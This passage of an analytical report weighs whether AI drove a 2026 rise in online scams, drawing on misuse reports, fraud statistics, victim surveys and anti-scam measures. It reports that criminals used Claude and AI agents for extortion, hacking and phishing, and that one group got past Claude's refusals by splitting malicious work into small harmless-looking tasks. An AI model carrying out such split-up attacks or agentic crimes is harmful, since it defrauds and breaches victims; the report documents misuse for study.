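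This was a writing aid, since people still had to build the relationship and ask for money. The number of users doesn't show how many were scammers or how much their victims lost.

The same report describes a criminal who connected Claude to other software to analyse data from password-stealing malware and profile the victims. This use fits the description of an automated component, because someone else's malware had already stolen the data and profiling victims does not itself steal money. Other fraud cases in the report involved a store for stolen cards and services that supplied synthetic identities.

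Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Scams and fraud are one of its seven areas, and its cases include a network of fake dating apps. In another case, a French-speaking criminal developed an online shop that sold stolen payment card records along with the owners' personal details and a map of their addresses. Claude again served as a writing aid, this time by helping with the shop's code. The criminal accessed Claude with a key stolen from another organisation, which was therefore paying for the use.

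The criminal was one of several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of this work.

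Anthropic's closest example to an automated phishing business is a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI workflows to research and register domains, set up hosting, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. People mostly stepped in to refine the workflows' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly connected with Ukraine and European governments, and took emails from at least eight.

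A criminal imitating a bank would need the same steps, so the case shows that agents can run most of a phishing campaign, but not that ordinary phishers use them that way. A spy agency may be willing to spend months building a system to read a few diplomats' emails, while a phisher who wants card numbers can rent a kit.

Outside investigators have documented the use of AI agents in crimes clearly committed for money. According to Claims Journal, the Israeli security company Gambit Security reported in September 2026 that AI agents had driven a hacking spree that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. A year earlier, criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting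 AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

| Case | Role of the AI | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scam bot, 2025 | Writing aid | Over 10,000 monthly users, losses unknown |
| Stolen-card shop, 2026 | Writing aid, for code | Sales unknown |
| Profiling of malware victims, 2025 | Automated component | Losses unknown |
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Agent | At least 17 organisations targeted |
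| ShinyHunters affiliate, 2026 | Agent | Data from about 200 customers of one company |
| Suspected Russian espionage, 2026 | Agent | Emails from at least eight organisations |
| Spree reported by Gambit Security, 2026 | Agent | At least 600,000 card records stolen |
| Hacker using Cairn, 2026 | Agent | Over 100 companies breached, data loss unclear |

In all five agent cases, the agents attacked or infiltrated organisations. The romance bot, the case that involved tricking consumers into paying, used AI only to help people write. Agents may be better suited to hacking than to scams. But investigators are also more likely to notice a hacking agent, because it leaves traces on its victims' computers, while a romance scam agent's messages look much like ordinary conversation.

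The word "autonomous" can also hide how much people still do. In the hacking operations that Anthropic describes in its 2026 report, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while agents did most of the work in between. A criminal group using agents this way could still need far fewer skilled staff.

### What misuse reports leave out

Anthropic warns that the cases in its reports "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A scammer who asks for help with the spelling in a fake job advert wouldn't be included, however common such requests were. The reports can therefore show what criminals can do with AI, but not how often they do it.

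Anthropic also studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560 accounts, had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Anthropic chose these accounts because they were involved in cyberattacks, so the percentage doesn't measure how many fake-shop operators use an LLM.

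Anthropic can't see criminals who use another company's models or run a model on their own computers. The people it catches may also be less careful than those it misses. Fagerland's sample has the same weakness, since he found only hackers who had accidentally left their systems exposed.

Anthropic has commercial reasons both to withhold and to publish evidence of misuse, which can embarrass the company but also presents its models as powerful and its investigators as effective. Some of the details are unflattering. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious direct requests from an Iranian group that was building surveillance software and a phishing site, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Scammers could use the same approach, and many of their tasks, such as translating a product description, already look harmless.

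### How much crime involves AI?

Several widely quoted statistics seem to answer this question, but they measure very different things.

Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crimes in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026). The FBI's annual totals for internet crime come from complaints. If this figure does too, a loss can count as AI-related only if the victim or an investigator recognised that AI was used. Someone may realise afterwards that a relative's voice on the phone was cloned, but they would rarely know that an LLM had edited an email. The $893 million may therefore leave out many losses involving AI.

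The FBI's total also doesn't show how much AI added to losses. If a victim sends $50,000 to a fake investment platform after reading AI-written messages, the whole $50,000 counts as AI-related. But a human scammer might have persuaded the same person without AI, so the extra loss due to AI could be anything from nothing to $50,000.

Muncaster (2026), in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, reports Interpol's finding that AI-driven crime made up 55% of all reported digital crime in Africa. Interpol drew on data from its 36 African member countries, but Muncaster's account doesn't explain how police decided that a crime was AI-driven. Police forces would have the same difficulty as the FBI in spotting an LLM's work, so a majority share suggests a very broad definition. Interpol's examples also suggest a broad definition, since they include ransomware from the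 Qilin and Akira gangs, both of which were already operating in 2023, before capable AI agents were widely available.

According to the same Interpol report, cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, partly because of AI-powered scams. Neal Jetton, who directs Interpol's cybercrime unit, said that AI "is automating every stage of a cyber-attack". But Interpol also blames criminal services sold online and poor data sharing between banks, telecoms companies and police, neither of which requires AI. Muncaster does not say how much each cause contributed.

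ADEX reports that AI was involved in 52% of the ad fraud schemes it detected. That can include an otherwise ordinary scam advert with one AI-generated photograph, as well as a scheme in which software writes, tests and replaces every advert. The figure also counts a scheme that earned $100 the same as one that earned $1 million. ADEX sees only the fraud that its own systems catch, so the true share would be lower if AI-generated adverts are easier to recognise, and higher if AI helps fraudsters avoid detection.

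LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud detection, found that traffic from AI agents rose by 450% between January and December 2025, Computer Weekly reports. The figure measures traffic, not crime, and a small starting number can produce a large percentage increase. It also compares the month after Christmas with a month in the holiday shopping season.

Many of those agents were probably working for honest customers. When a shopper asks an assistant to find and order a pair of boots, the shop records a visit from an AI agent. Reuben Koh, Akamai's director of security technology and strategy in the region, told Computer Weekly that merchants can no longer block all automated visitors, because fewer humans are coming to their sites. Akamai is working with the payment company Visa on ways to recognise legitimate agents. Akamai also has a commercial interest here, but merchants wouldn't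 need such a system if nearly all agents were criminal.

Other results from LexisNexis suggest that fraud doesn't rise in proportion to agent traffic. Fraud attacks grew by only 8% in the year that agent traffic rose by 450%. Attacks by malicious bots rose by 59%, but bots include simple scripts that use no AI. The biggest source of fraud, at 38.3% of reported cases, was companies' own customers, who, for example, falsely claimed that a parcel never arrived. The figures are consistent with the claim by Stephen Topliss, the company's vice-president of fraud and identity, that criminals are expanding their automation, but they don't show how much of that automation relies on LLMs.

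Akamai's own bot figures need similar care. The company attributed the 300% rise in AI bot activity in its 2025 report to programs copying content from websites, and by its count AI bots still made up just under 1% of all bot traffic. Mitchell reports that in online commerce, more than 70% of the AI bot activity Akamai flagged came from crawlers collecting product data and prices to train AI models, which retailers may dislike but which isn't fraud against their customers.

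### Did AI cause the rise in scams?

The timing is consistent with AI playing a part. Ji says that the tools improved markedly over the past year or so, and scam detections doubled during much of the same period. But the published comparison has only two points, so it can't show whether growth sped up as the tools improved. Scams could have been doubling every nine months since 2021, in which case better AI would not have changed the growth rate.

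Akamai had offered another explanation in its 2025 report, before most of the rise took place. It said that fraud as a service had dramatically lowered the barriers to entry. It was more cautious about AI, writing that a new generation of LLM bots was "(potentially)" automating attacks on a massive scale.

The pattern of growth doesn't fit well with AI being the main cause. Muncaster's October article lists AI among the causes of the rise in phishing, but not of the faster rise in scams. If AI were the main cause of both, phishing might be expected to grow faster, since that is where Akamai emphasises AI's role. This isn't conclusive, because AI could have helped scammers in ways Akamai didn't mention, such as translating shops into more languages.

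AI saves criminals little when they run fake shops, the type of scam that web monitoring finds most easily. The criminal group BogusBazaar was already running fake shops in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

The growth in scams that Akamai reported wouldn't require many new criminals. If each detection is a domain, about 27 more networks the size of DoppelCart would account for all of it.

Organised scam centres are another possible cause. Of the African countries in Interpol's assessment, 72% reported having them. More centres would mean more workers contacting victims, with or without AI. The centres explain growth in romance and investment scams better than growth in fake shops, because hundreds of workers can send their victims to the same fake investment platform.

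Phishers are replacing their sites faster, but that isn't clear evidence that they use AI. Lagonsin reports that some put up a new site within hours of a takedown. The espionage group's automated workflows could presumably do that, but so could someone with an ordinary phishing kit.

AI may have increased the count without helping any criminals, because security teams also use it to find related sites. If investigators can follow a lead to 1,000 related shops instead of 50, they will detect more shops even if the total number stays the same.

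These causes also overlap. Suppose a criminal uses an LLM to write a better shop kit and sells it to 100 groups, which open 1,000 shops each. AI contributed to all 100,000 shops, but the groups might have opened nearly as many with an older kit. Measuring how many scams AI caused would mean counting only those that wouldn't exist without it, and there might be few of them.

Cheap kits, domains and adverts are enough to explain a doubling in the number of fake shops. AI probably helped, but no published figure shows by how much. The evidence that AI helps criminals is stronger for phishing. Experiments have shown that personalised emails work better and cost only cents, and an espionage group has automated most of the process.

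### Data that would separate the explanations

If Bolster published quarterly figures back to 2021 for the same brands and sources, they would show whether growth sped up as models improved. A steady rise since before ChatGPT's release would suggest that AI made little difference.

Breaking down the scam total would also help show whether AI caused the increase. If the extra pages were mostly copies of kits that investigators had known for years, AI would be an unlikely cause. Thousands of scam shops with freshly written code and no common template would be harder to explain without AI. A sudden spread into languages that scammers had neglected would also point to LLMs, especially if the translations were good. Bolster already links pages by their shared code, so it could probably make at least a rough comparison.

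Even then, web pages can't show how much work went into them. The best evidence would come from criminals' own records, which police sometimes seize and researchers occasionally find exposed, as Fagerland did. Accounts from before and after a group adopted AI would show what it spent on models, adverts, domains and wages. If ten people ran 100 shops in 2024 and the same ten ran 200 in 2026, AI might have doubled their output. If the group had hired ten more people and bought twice as many adverts, the growth would have come from the extra staff and advertising.

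## Whether other counts, losses and victim surveys show the same shift

Other organisations also track scams and phishing, most of them without Bolster's scanners or client list. Their figures can help show whether scams multiplied or Bolster just found more of them. But these organisations count very different things, from phishing sites to lost savings, and few count scams and phishing side by side.

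### Phishing sites

APWG, the industry body that collects phishing reports, provides the best check on the phishing half of Akamai's comparison. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) records 1,069,681 phishing attacks from April to June 2026, up 20% from 892,494 from July to September 2025. Bolster's phishing detections apparently rose by 61% over the same nine months.

APWG uses "attack" to mean a phishing site. A phisher can give every recipient a different address that leads to the same site, so APWG groups addresses with the same base and counts each group once. Its total is between a sixth and a fifth of the 5.2 to 6.4 million phishing detections that Akamai's figures imply for the same quarter. Bolster may see many sites that nobody reports to APWG, or it may count several pages on each site. If it counts pages, a 61% rise in pages and a 20% rise in sites could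 both be right, provided the average site had about a third more pages than before.

APWG's count relies on phishing emails that members and the public report, so it probably misses a lot of phishing that arrives by text message or advert. Some email systems also stop people from forwarding dangerous-looking messages to APWG. The number of separate email campaigns in its reports fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then returned to 83,951 in the second. Phishers may have paused, but forwarding problems could also explain the drop and recovery.

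The choice of quarters matters even more. If June 2026 had matched the average of April and May, the rise would have been 8% instead of 20%. Phishing was also 5% lower than in the second quarter of 2025, when APWG recorded 1,130,393 attacks. APWG's yearly totals barely moved, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. Akamai's comparison starts in the same fairly quiet summer quarter as the 20% rise, so part of Bolster's 61% may be a recovery.

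APWG's figure also allows a rough correction to the scam total. Suppose phishing really rose by 20%, and the rest of Bolster's 61% increase came from new clients and better scanning. If those changes inflated the scam count by the same proportion, scams rose by about 49% instead of 100%. That would still be rapid growth, and the ranking would stay as Akamai reported it.

Akamai has a separate set of phishing data, drawn from the online shops and other commerce companies it protects. *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) puts the average daily phishing count at 56,600 in February 2026 and 134,600 in April, a rise of 138%. At April's rate, a full quarter would bring about 12 million, roughly twice the highest possible total for all of Bolster's phishing detections. Akamai must therefore be counting something more frequent than new phishing pages, perhaps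 attempts to open them. APWG's figures show no such surge, since its April total was almost the same as its monthly average for the first quarter.

### Fake shops and social media

The strongest independent evidence that scams grew comes from the security company Gen. Lagonsin reports that Gen blocked 114.2 million fake-shop attacks in the first half of 2026, more than double the previous level.

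However, Gen counts blocked attacks rather than fake shops. One shop with a successful advert could attract thousands of Gen's customers, and each blocked visit would presumably add to the total. The figure is therefore better evidence that more people tried to visit fake shops than that criminals built more of them. Wider monitoring can also raise Gen's numbers. Gen acknowledged this when it reported a 734% rise in alerts about bank account activity, but it didn't give that explanation for fake shops.

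ZeroFox, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, looks for threats to its clients on social media. Scams made up 22.7% of the threats it found in the second quarter of 2026, and phishing made up 3.5%. ZeroFox thinks the low share of phishing reflects a move away from conventional password theft. But phishing pages usually sit on websites, and a social media post may only link to them, so phishing's share of social media threats may always have been small.

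ZeroFox's definitions also differ from Akamai's. Its scam category includes content that tricks people into giving up personal information, which Akamai might count as phishing. Impersonation, which ZeroFox describes as a frequent first step in a scam, is the largest category in its data, at 32.7%.

ZeroFox reported that threats in adverts on Meta's platforms rose by 571% between the first and second quarters. APWG points out that this is a growth rate, not a number of incidents. The increase could be from 100 malicious adverts to 671 or from 100,000 to 671,000. The rise still fits with the heavy use of Facebook adverts in the ticket scams that Group-IB and CloudSEK investigated.

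| Source | Unit | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolster | Scam detections | Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | Up 100% |
| Bolster | Phishing detections | Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | Up 61% |
| APWG | Phishing sites | Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | Up 20% |
| Akamai, commerce customers | Daily phishing volume | February to April 2026 | Up 138% |
| Gen | Blocked fake-shop attacks | First half of 2026 | More than doubled |
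| ZeroFox | Threats on social media | Q2 2026 | Scams 22.7%, phishing 3.5% |

### What the public reports in surveys

Surveys can show how many people encounter scams or fall for them, which web monitoring can't. F-Secure asked 10,000 consumers in several countries and found that 56% encountered scam attempts at least once a month, the same share as a year earlier. That seems hard to reconcile with a doubling of scam detections.

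The question is too coarse to settle the matter, though, because someone who went from one attempt a month to ten would still be in the 56%. More pages also don't necessarily mean more encounters, since criminals may be replacing their shops more often.

In the survey, the share of people who lost money did rise among those who said they had fallen victim, from 22% to 52%. This would fit Muncaster's explanation that criminals want more direct income, but such a large jump in one year is suspicious, and a change in the wording or order of the questions could have contributed to it. Fraud reports to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) showed a smaller change of the same kind earlier. In 2024, the number of reports stayed about the same, while the share of people reporting a loss rose from 27% to 38%.

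F-Secure's results contradict Gen's on fake shops. Shopping scams fell from 16% of the attempts people described in 2025 to 6% in 2026, while fake invoices rose from 6% to 20%. F-Secure suggests that criminals may have moved to other methods, or that better protection now keeps fake shops away from shoppers. If protection is the reason, Gen's software could be blocking more fake shops while people notice fewer of them. People also may not recognize a convincing fake shop as a scam until their order fails to arrive, which would help explain why shopping scams made up 12% of victims' cases but only 6% of attempts.

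Several other surveys give a figure for only one year, so they can't show a trend, but they do show how much the figure depends on the definition of a victim.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) used a random sample of 5,173 American adults and counted only people who had been deceived into losing money. By that measure, 6% were victims in 2025, or about 15 million people. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) includes people who lost only data and reports 9%. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 17% of adults had at some point lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam, including those who later got it back. Help Net Security reports that Bitdefender found one in seven consumers had fallen victim in the past year.

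| Source | Who counts as a victim | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults deceived into losing money | 2025 | 6% |
| GASA | US adults who lost money or data | Past year | 9% |
| Bitdefender | Consumers who fell for a scam | Past year | About 14% |
| F-Secure | Consumers who fell for a scam, with or without a loss | Past year | 19% |
| Consumer Reports | US adults who lost money, even temporarily | Lifetime | 17% |

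F-Secure's yearly figure is higher than the lifetime figure from Consumer Reports, partly because nearly half of the victims in F-Secure's sample did not report losing money. F-Secure's sample also includes Vietnam, where 43% of people said they had fallen victim.

None of these surveys compares scams with phishing as Akamai defines them, and Gallup's results suggest that such a comparison would be difficult. The victim personally sent the money in 49% of cases, and 44% of victims gave the scammer account details or other identifying information, but many victims could have done both.

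### Money lost

Official loss figures rose in 2025 and 2026, but by much less than Bolster's scam count. People reported $20.877 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, up 26%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The number of complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

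The FTC's figures show a similar pattern. Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) gives about 3 million fraud reports for 2025, compared with 2.6 million in 2024. Losses rose by about 27%, from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion. The two American totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so the same loss can appear in both.

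UK Finance, the British banking industry body, divides the payment fraud its members report into authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into making a bank transfer, and unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal uses the customer's card or account without permission. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026 while unauthorised losses fell slightly.

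| Source | Unit | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Reported losses | 2024 to 2025 | Up 26% to $20.9 billion |
| FTC | Reported losses | 2024 to 2025 | Up 27% to $15.9 billion |
| UK Finance | Authorised losses | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Up 22% to £316 million |
| UK Finance | Unauthorised losses | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Down 2% to £343.5 million |

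The British increase mostly came before 2026. UK Finance reported authorised losses of £257.5 million for the first half of 2025, and UK Finance (2026) reported £576.4 million for the whole year. Losses in the second half were therefore about £319 million, slightly more than in the first half of 2026. Christmas shopping may raise losses in the second half of each year, but losses were roughly flat during much of the period in which Bolster's scam count doubled.

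### Why a few investment scams dominate the losses

Investment scams made up about 7% of complaints to the FBI but 41% of the money reported lost, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026). The 72,984 complaints involved losses of $8.65 billion, an average of around $118,500 each. If 10,000 shoppers each lost $100 to a fake shop, their combined loss would be $1 million, less than nine investment scam victims would lose at that average.

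The same imbalance appears in Britain. Purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, made up 71% of authorised cases in 2025 but only £118.1 million of the losses, while investment scams accounted for £221.5 million. LBC reports that the average loss in the first half of 2025 was £661 for a purchase scam and £15,098 for an investment scam.

Loss totals can therefore rise sharply without any increase in the number of scams. This seems to have happened to some extent in the United States, where an FTC official told Congress that the growth in losses since 2020 came largely from more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more (The Daily Hodl, 2026). Losses to scams that began on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), but that figure also doesn't show whether the number of scams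 rose.

For fake shops, purchase scam figures are the closest official match to Akamai's finding. Losses to purchase scams in Britain rose by 20% in 2025, while authorised fraud cases of all kinds rose by 7%. Both figures leave out card payments, which many fake shops prefer, so they could miss much of any increase.

### What victims don't report

Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults at least $68 billion in 2025, over four times the losses in the FTC's data. Victims reported only 13% of the scams in its survey to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Most either told their bank or a payment app, or told nobody, and 75% of those who told nobody didn't think reporting would get their money back.

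People are more likely to report large losses. Federal authorities received reports of 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more, compared with 3% of those costing less than $125. This makes complaint data a poor guide to fake shops, whose customers often lose around $100. It also makes the average reported loss higher than the average for all scams. Even in Gallup's survey, which reached people who never complained, a few large losses pulled the mean up to $5,578, while the median was $500.

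Estimates of the true total vary widely. The FTC has said that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Consumer Federation of America (2026) puts the cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion in 2025, up 25.8%. But it bases that estimate on the FBI's complaints, so it doesn't independently confirm that losses grew. This is presumably why its growth rate is almost identical to the FBI's 26%.

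Changes in reporting can look like changes in crime. If the share of victims who complained rose from 13% to 15%, complaints would rise by 15% even with no increase in scams. The FTC's reports grew by about that much in 2025. Publicity about scams or an easier online form could plausibly raise the share of victims who complain by that much.

### Have scams overtaken other fraud in money?

The British figures come closest to showing the change in ranking that Akamai reported. Authorised fraud rose from about 42% of payment fraud losses in the first half of 2025 to 48% a year later, but unauthorised fraud still caused £27.5 million more in losses. There were also far more unauthorised cases, with 1.64 million in six months compared with 248,070 authorised cases in the whole of 2025.

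However, authorised and unauthorised fraud don't correspond to scams and phishing. Unauthorised fraud includes emptying an account with a phished password, but also using a stolen card. If a victim clicks on a phishing email and a caller then persuades them to transfer their savings, the loss counts as authorised.

The news site PYMNTS has reported a similar trend in the fraud that banks deal with. It published *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) and, eleven days later, an article on scams gaining ten percentage points. If both figures describe the same data, scams' share nearly doubled from about 12%. Other fraud still took more than three-quarters of the money. By contrast, what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud made up 85% of the losses reported to it. Bank totals probably include many stolen-card cases in which the owner gets a refund and never contacts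 the FBI.

Two other sets of records point away from scams. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the first six months of a year. Cifas, the fraud prevention body that supplied the figures, says account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase.

The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a US non-profit that helps victims, found for the first time that criminals gaining access to people's devices were a bigger problem than scams for adults aged 35 to 64 (eDiscovery Today, 2026). The finding is based on the experiences of more than 6,000 people between April 2025 and March 2026. People who ask the ITRC for help aren't typical of all fraud victims, since someone who lost $80 to a fake shop has little reason to call an identity theft charity. Taken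 alone, though, the report suggests that scams were losing ground.

### The finding on suicidal thoughts

On 28 October 2026, around the time of Akamai's report, the ITRC published a survey of the harm that scams and identity theft do to victims. According to Muncaster, it found that over 80% of American scam victims had suicidal thoughts after the crime.

The survey covered two groups, 1,111 American adults and 197 victims who had contacted the ITRC in the previous year, according to *Shame and sleepless nights haunt scam victims* (Pogorelec, 2026). The result on suicidal thoughts appears to come from the scam victims in the first group. If 6% of that group were victims, as in Gallup's survey, the percentage is based on about 67 people and has a margin of error of around ten percentage points either way.

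Chance alone can't explain the 80% figure, but it may reflect who was in the group. In the same group, 78.9% of scam victims had paid someone who promised to recover their money, fix their credit or catch the scammer, and some had lost at least $100,000. They seem to have fared much worse than the typical victim in Gallup's survey, who lost $500. Careless answers can also distort the results for a small group. If 3% of the 1,111 respondents said yes to everything, they would add 33 supposed victims who reported every problem in the survey.

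Gallup's results make it unlikely that the 80% applies to scam victims in general. If it did, about 12 million Americans would have had suicidal thoughts because of scams in 2025. But in Gallup's survey, only 28% of people whose household had experienced a scam described the effect on their mental health as very negative, and another 45% called it moderately negative.

Results in the ITRC's previous survey varied widely depending on who was asked. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Scam Victims Have Considered Self-Harm* reports that a quarter of general consumers had seriously considered self-harm after an identity crime. The figure was 68% among people who identified themselves as victims and 14% among those who had contacted the ITRC. The lower figure may reflect good advice or who replied. Only 4% of the victims the ITRC emailed completed the questionnaire, according to the Identity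 Theft Resource Center's *ITRC 2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025).

The distress is serious even if the percentage is a large overestimate. If one scam victim in 100 had suicidal thoughts, that would be about 150,000 Americans a year. Other answers in the 2026 survey suggest that being ignored, blamed or ashamed makes the distress worse. Among scam victims in the general group, 87.9% had asked an organisation for help and received no response, and 67.2% said organisations had made them feel it was their own fault. Among those who had contacted the ITRC, 54.8% felt ashamed or embarrassed.

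### Growth is easier to confirm than the change in rank

Other data support the claim that scams grew, but not that they doubled everywhere. Gen's figures show at least as large an increase in fake-shop attacks, while official losses rose by roughly a quarter and F-Secure found no change in how many people encountered scams every month. Most of this evidence is consistent with a large rise in fake-shop activity and a smaller rise in total harm, because fake shops account for many web pages but fairly little of the money lost.

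Whether scams overtook phishing depends on how finely an organisation divides scams into categories. Bitdefender treats phishing as a type of web scam and ranks it first, with about a quarter of incidents, because it lists fake shops, investment scams and job scams separately. If everything except phishing is grouped into one category, as Akamai largely does, scams lead by about three to one.

Scams also outnumber phishing in complaints to the FBI. Phishing and spoofing (disguising a message's origin) drew 191,561 complaints in 2025, more than any other single category. But the FBI also received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud. Even if that total included every phishing complaint, the remaining complaints, roughly 261,000, would outnumber phishing.

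Some categories can't be sorted into phishing or scams because they have features of both. Imposter scams, the most common type of fraud in the FTC's data, cost people $3.5 billion in 2025 (FTC, 2026). The criminal impersonates someone trustworthy, as in Akamai's definition of phishing, and often gets the victim to pay, as in its definition of a scam.

None of these sources can confirm that scams overtook phishing in 2026, because none counted both under similar definitions before and after the change. Bitdefender, ZeroFox and the FBI each provide only a single ranking. Under Akamai's broad grouping, scams were already well ahead of phishing in the FBI's 2025 complaints, before Bolster recorded any change of rank.

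## Ways of stopping scams and how well they work

A criminal running a fake shop needs a domain, visitors, a page that browsers will open and a way to collect payment. Registrars, advertising platforms, browser makers, hosts and banks can each block one of these. They often have little financial reason to do so, because someone else bears most of the loss.

### Registering the domain

A registrar could stop a fake shop before it opens by checking the buyer's identity, holding bulk orders for review or refusing names that contain a brand. Phishing domains reach a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration, so these measures would act much earlier than most defences. But the registrar would pay for the checks and lose sales worth about $10 each, while shoppers and banks it has never dealt with would benefit.

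Registrars also have little evidence of fraud when a domain is new, because a domain with no website hasn't harmed anyone. If they had refused every new seasonal shopping domain in FortiGuard Labs' review, they would have turned away more than four other domains for each malicious one. Bulk buying is a better clue, since few legitimate shops need 1,200 .shop domains. But criminals can get around a limit on bulk orders by using several registrars, or by taking over expired domains as BogusBazaar did.

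Since April 2024, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has required registrars to act on well-evidenced reports that domains they sold with endings such as .com and .shop are being used for phishing, malware or a few other technical abuses. A shop that steals card details under a retailer's name probably counts as phishing, but one that takes the money and sends nothing may not, so whether the registrar has to act can depend on how the page is classified.

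### Checking adverts

Advertising platforms use software and human reviewers to check adverts, and they can make advertisers prove who they are. Adverts cost scammers far more than domains. Which? (2025) reports that scammers spent more than £21,000 in a month on over 250 Meta adverts, roughly £80 each, for one investment scam that used faked videos of the British prime minister.

A platform that rejects a scam advert pays for the check and gives up the income. Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham obtained internal documents in which Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that scams and other prohibited adverts would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or more than $16 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a selective view. Because the estimate includes other banned adverts, scams alone must have brought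 in less. According to Which?, Meta declined to provide an updated figure.

According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta expected up to $1 billion in fines over scam adverts while earning $3.5 billion every six months from high-risk ones. A $1 billion fine would equal less than two months of that income. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

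Meta charged some suspected scammers higher prices for ads instead of banning them. According to PPC Land, this reduced scam reports in Meta's tests and slightly reduced advertising revenue. This suggests the policy reduced scams, but a scammer with a profitable shop could still pay the higher price.

Advertisers can also return under new names. Reuters found that new agencies were placing prohibited adverts from China again a few months after Meta briefly cracked down on them, and that by mid-2025 those adverts made up about 16% of Meta's revenue from China. Stone accused Reuters of "misrepresenting the facts". A strategy change by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly led the China enforcement team to pause its work, but Stone said the change was meant to improve the teams' goals (Fortune, 2025).

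On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts that people in the EU saw billions of times. The Commission thinks Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted adverts in bulk and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It wants Meta to verify advertisers, train its reviewers better and share warnings with banks.

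Meta "firmly" rejected the EU regulator's finding and said it had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still contest the case. The maximum fine is 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or over $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

Meta's figures show that it removed many scam adverts, but not how many remained or how many people saw the removed ones first. In 2025 Meta told Which? that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 15 months. That could mean there were fewer scams, but if the Commission is right about the reporting tools, it could also mean that people found it hard to report them. A better measure would be how many times users saw scam adverts before Meta removed them.

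### Blocking the page

Someone who clicks on a scam advert may see a warning instead of the fake shop, because browsers check addresses against lists of known dangerous sites. A phone company, employer or security program can also refuse to look up a listed domain's IP address, so the page never loads. Blocking works even when a bulletproof host ignores complaints, and most users pay nothing extra for it. Browser makers and network operators pay to maintain the lists, and an honest shop listed by mistake loses customers.

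The main weakness of blocklists is that they are slow. In Oest and colleagues' study, the average phishing attack was mostly over by the time browser warnings took full effect. Blocklists have more time to help when a fake shop stays open for weeks. Gen's software blocks many fake-shop attacks, but its count doesn't measure how many of those visitors would have paid.

Criminals avoid blocklists by changing addresses and using cloaking. They also put pages on shared platforms such as GitHub Pages, where blocking the whole domain would cut off thousands of legitimate sites, so browsers have to list each fraudulent page separately. Criminals can then easily make another.

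### Taking down a site

A takedown removes the page for everyone, including people whose browsers gave no warning. It usually goes like this:

1. An investigator confirms the fraud and saves the address, screenshots, page code and time of the visit. If the site uses cloaking, the report also has to explain how to see the fraudulent version, for example by visiting on a phone in a particular country.
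2. The investigator looks up the site's IP address to find the host and the registration record to find the registrar. Some sites sit behind a delivery service that hides the host, which adds another company to contact.
3. The investigator sends the evidence to each company that could act. The host can delete the pages, the registrar can suspend the domain, and a social network can close the account promoting the site.
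4. Staff or software at each company check the report. They may ask for more evidence, warn the customer or do nothing.
5. The investigator revisits the site from several places to make sure it has gone, and keeps checking in case it returns.

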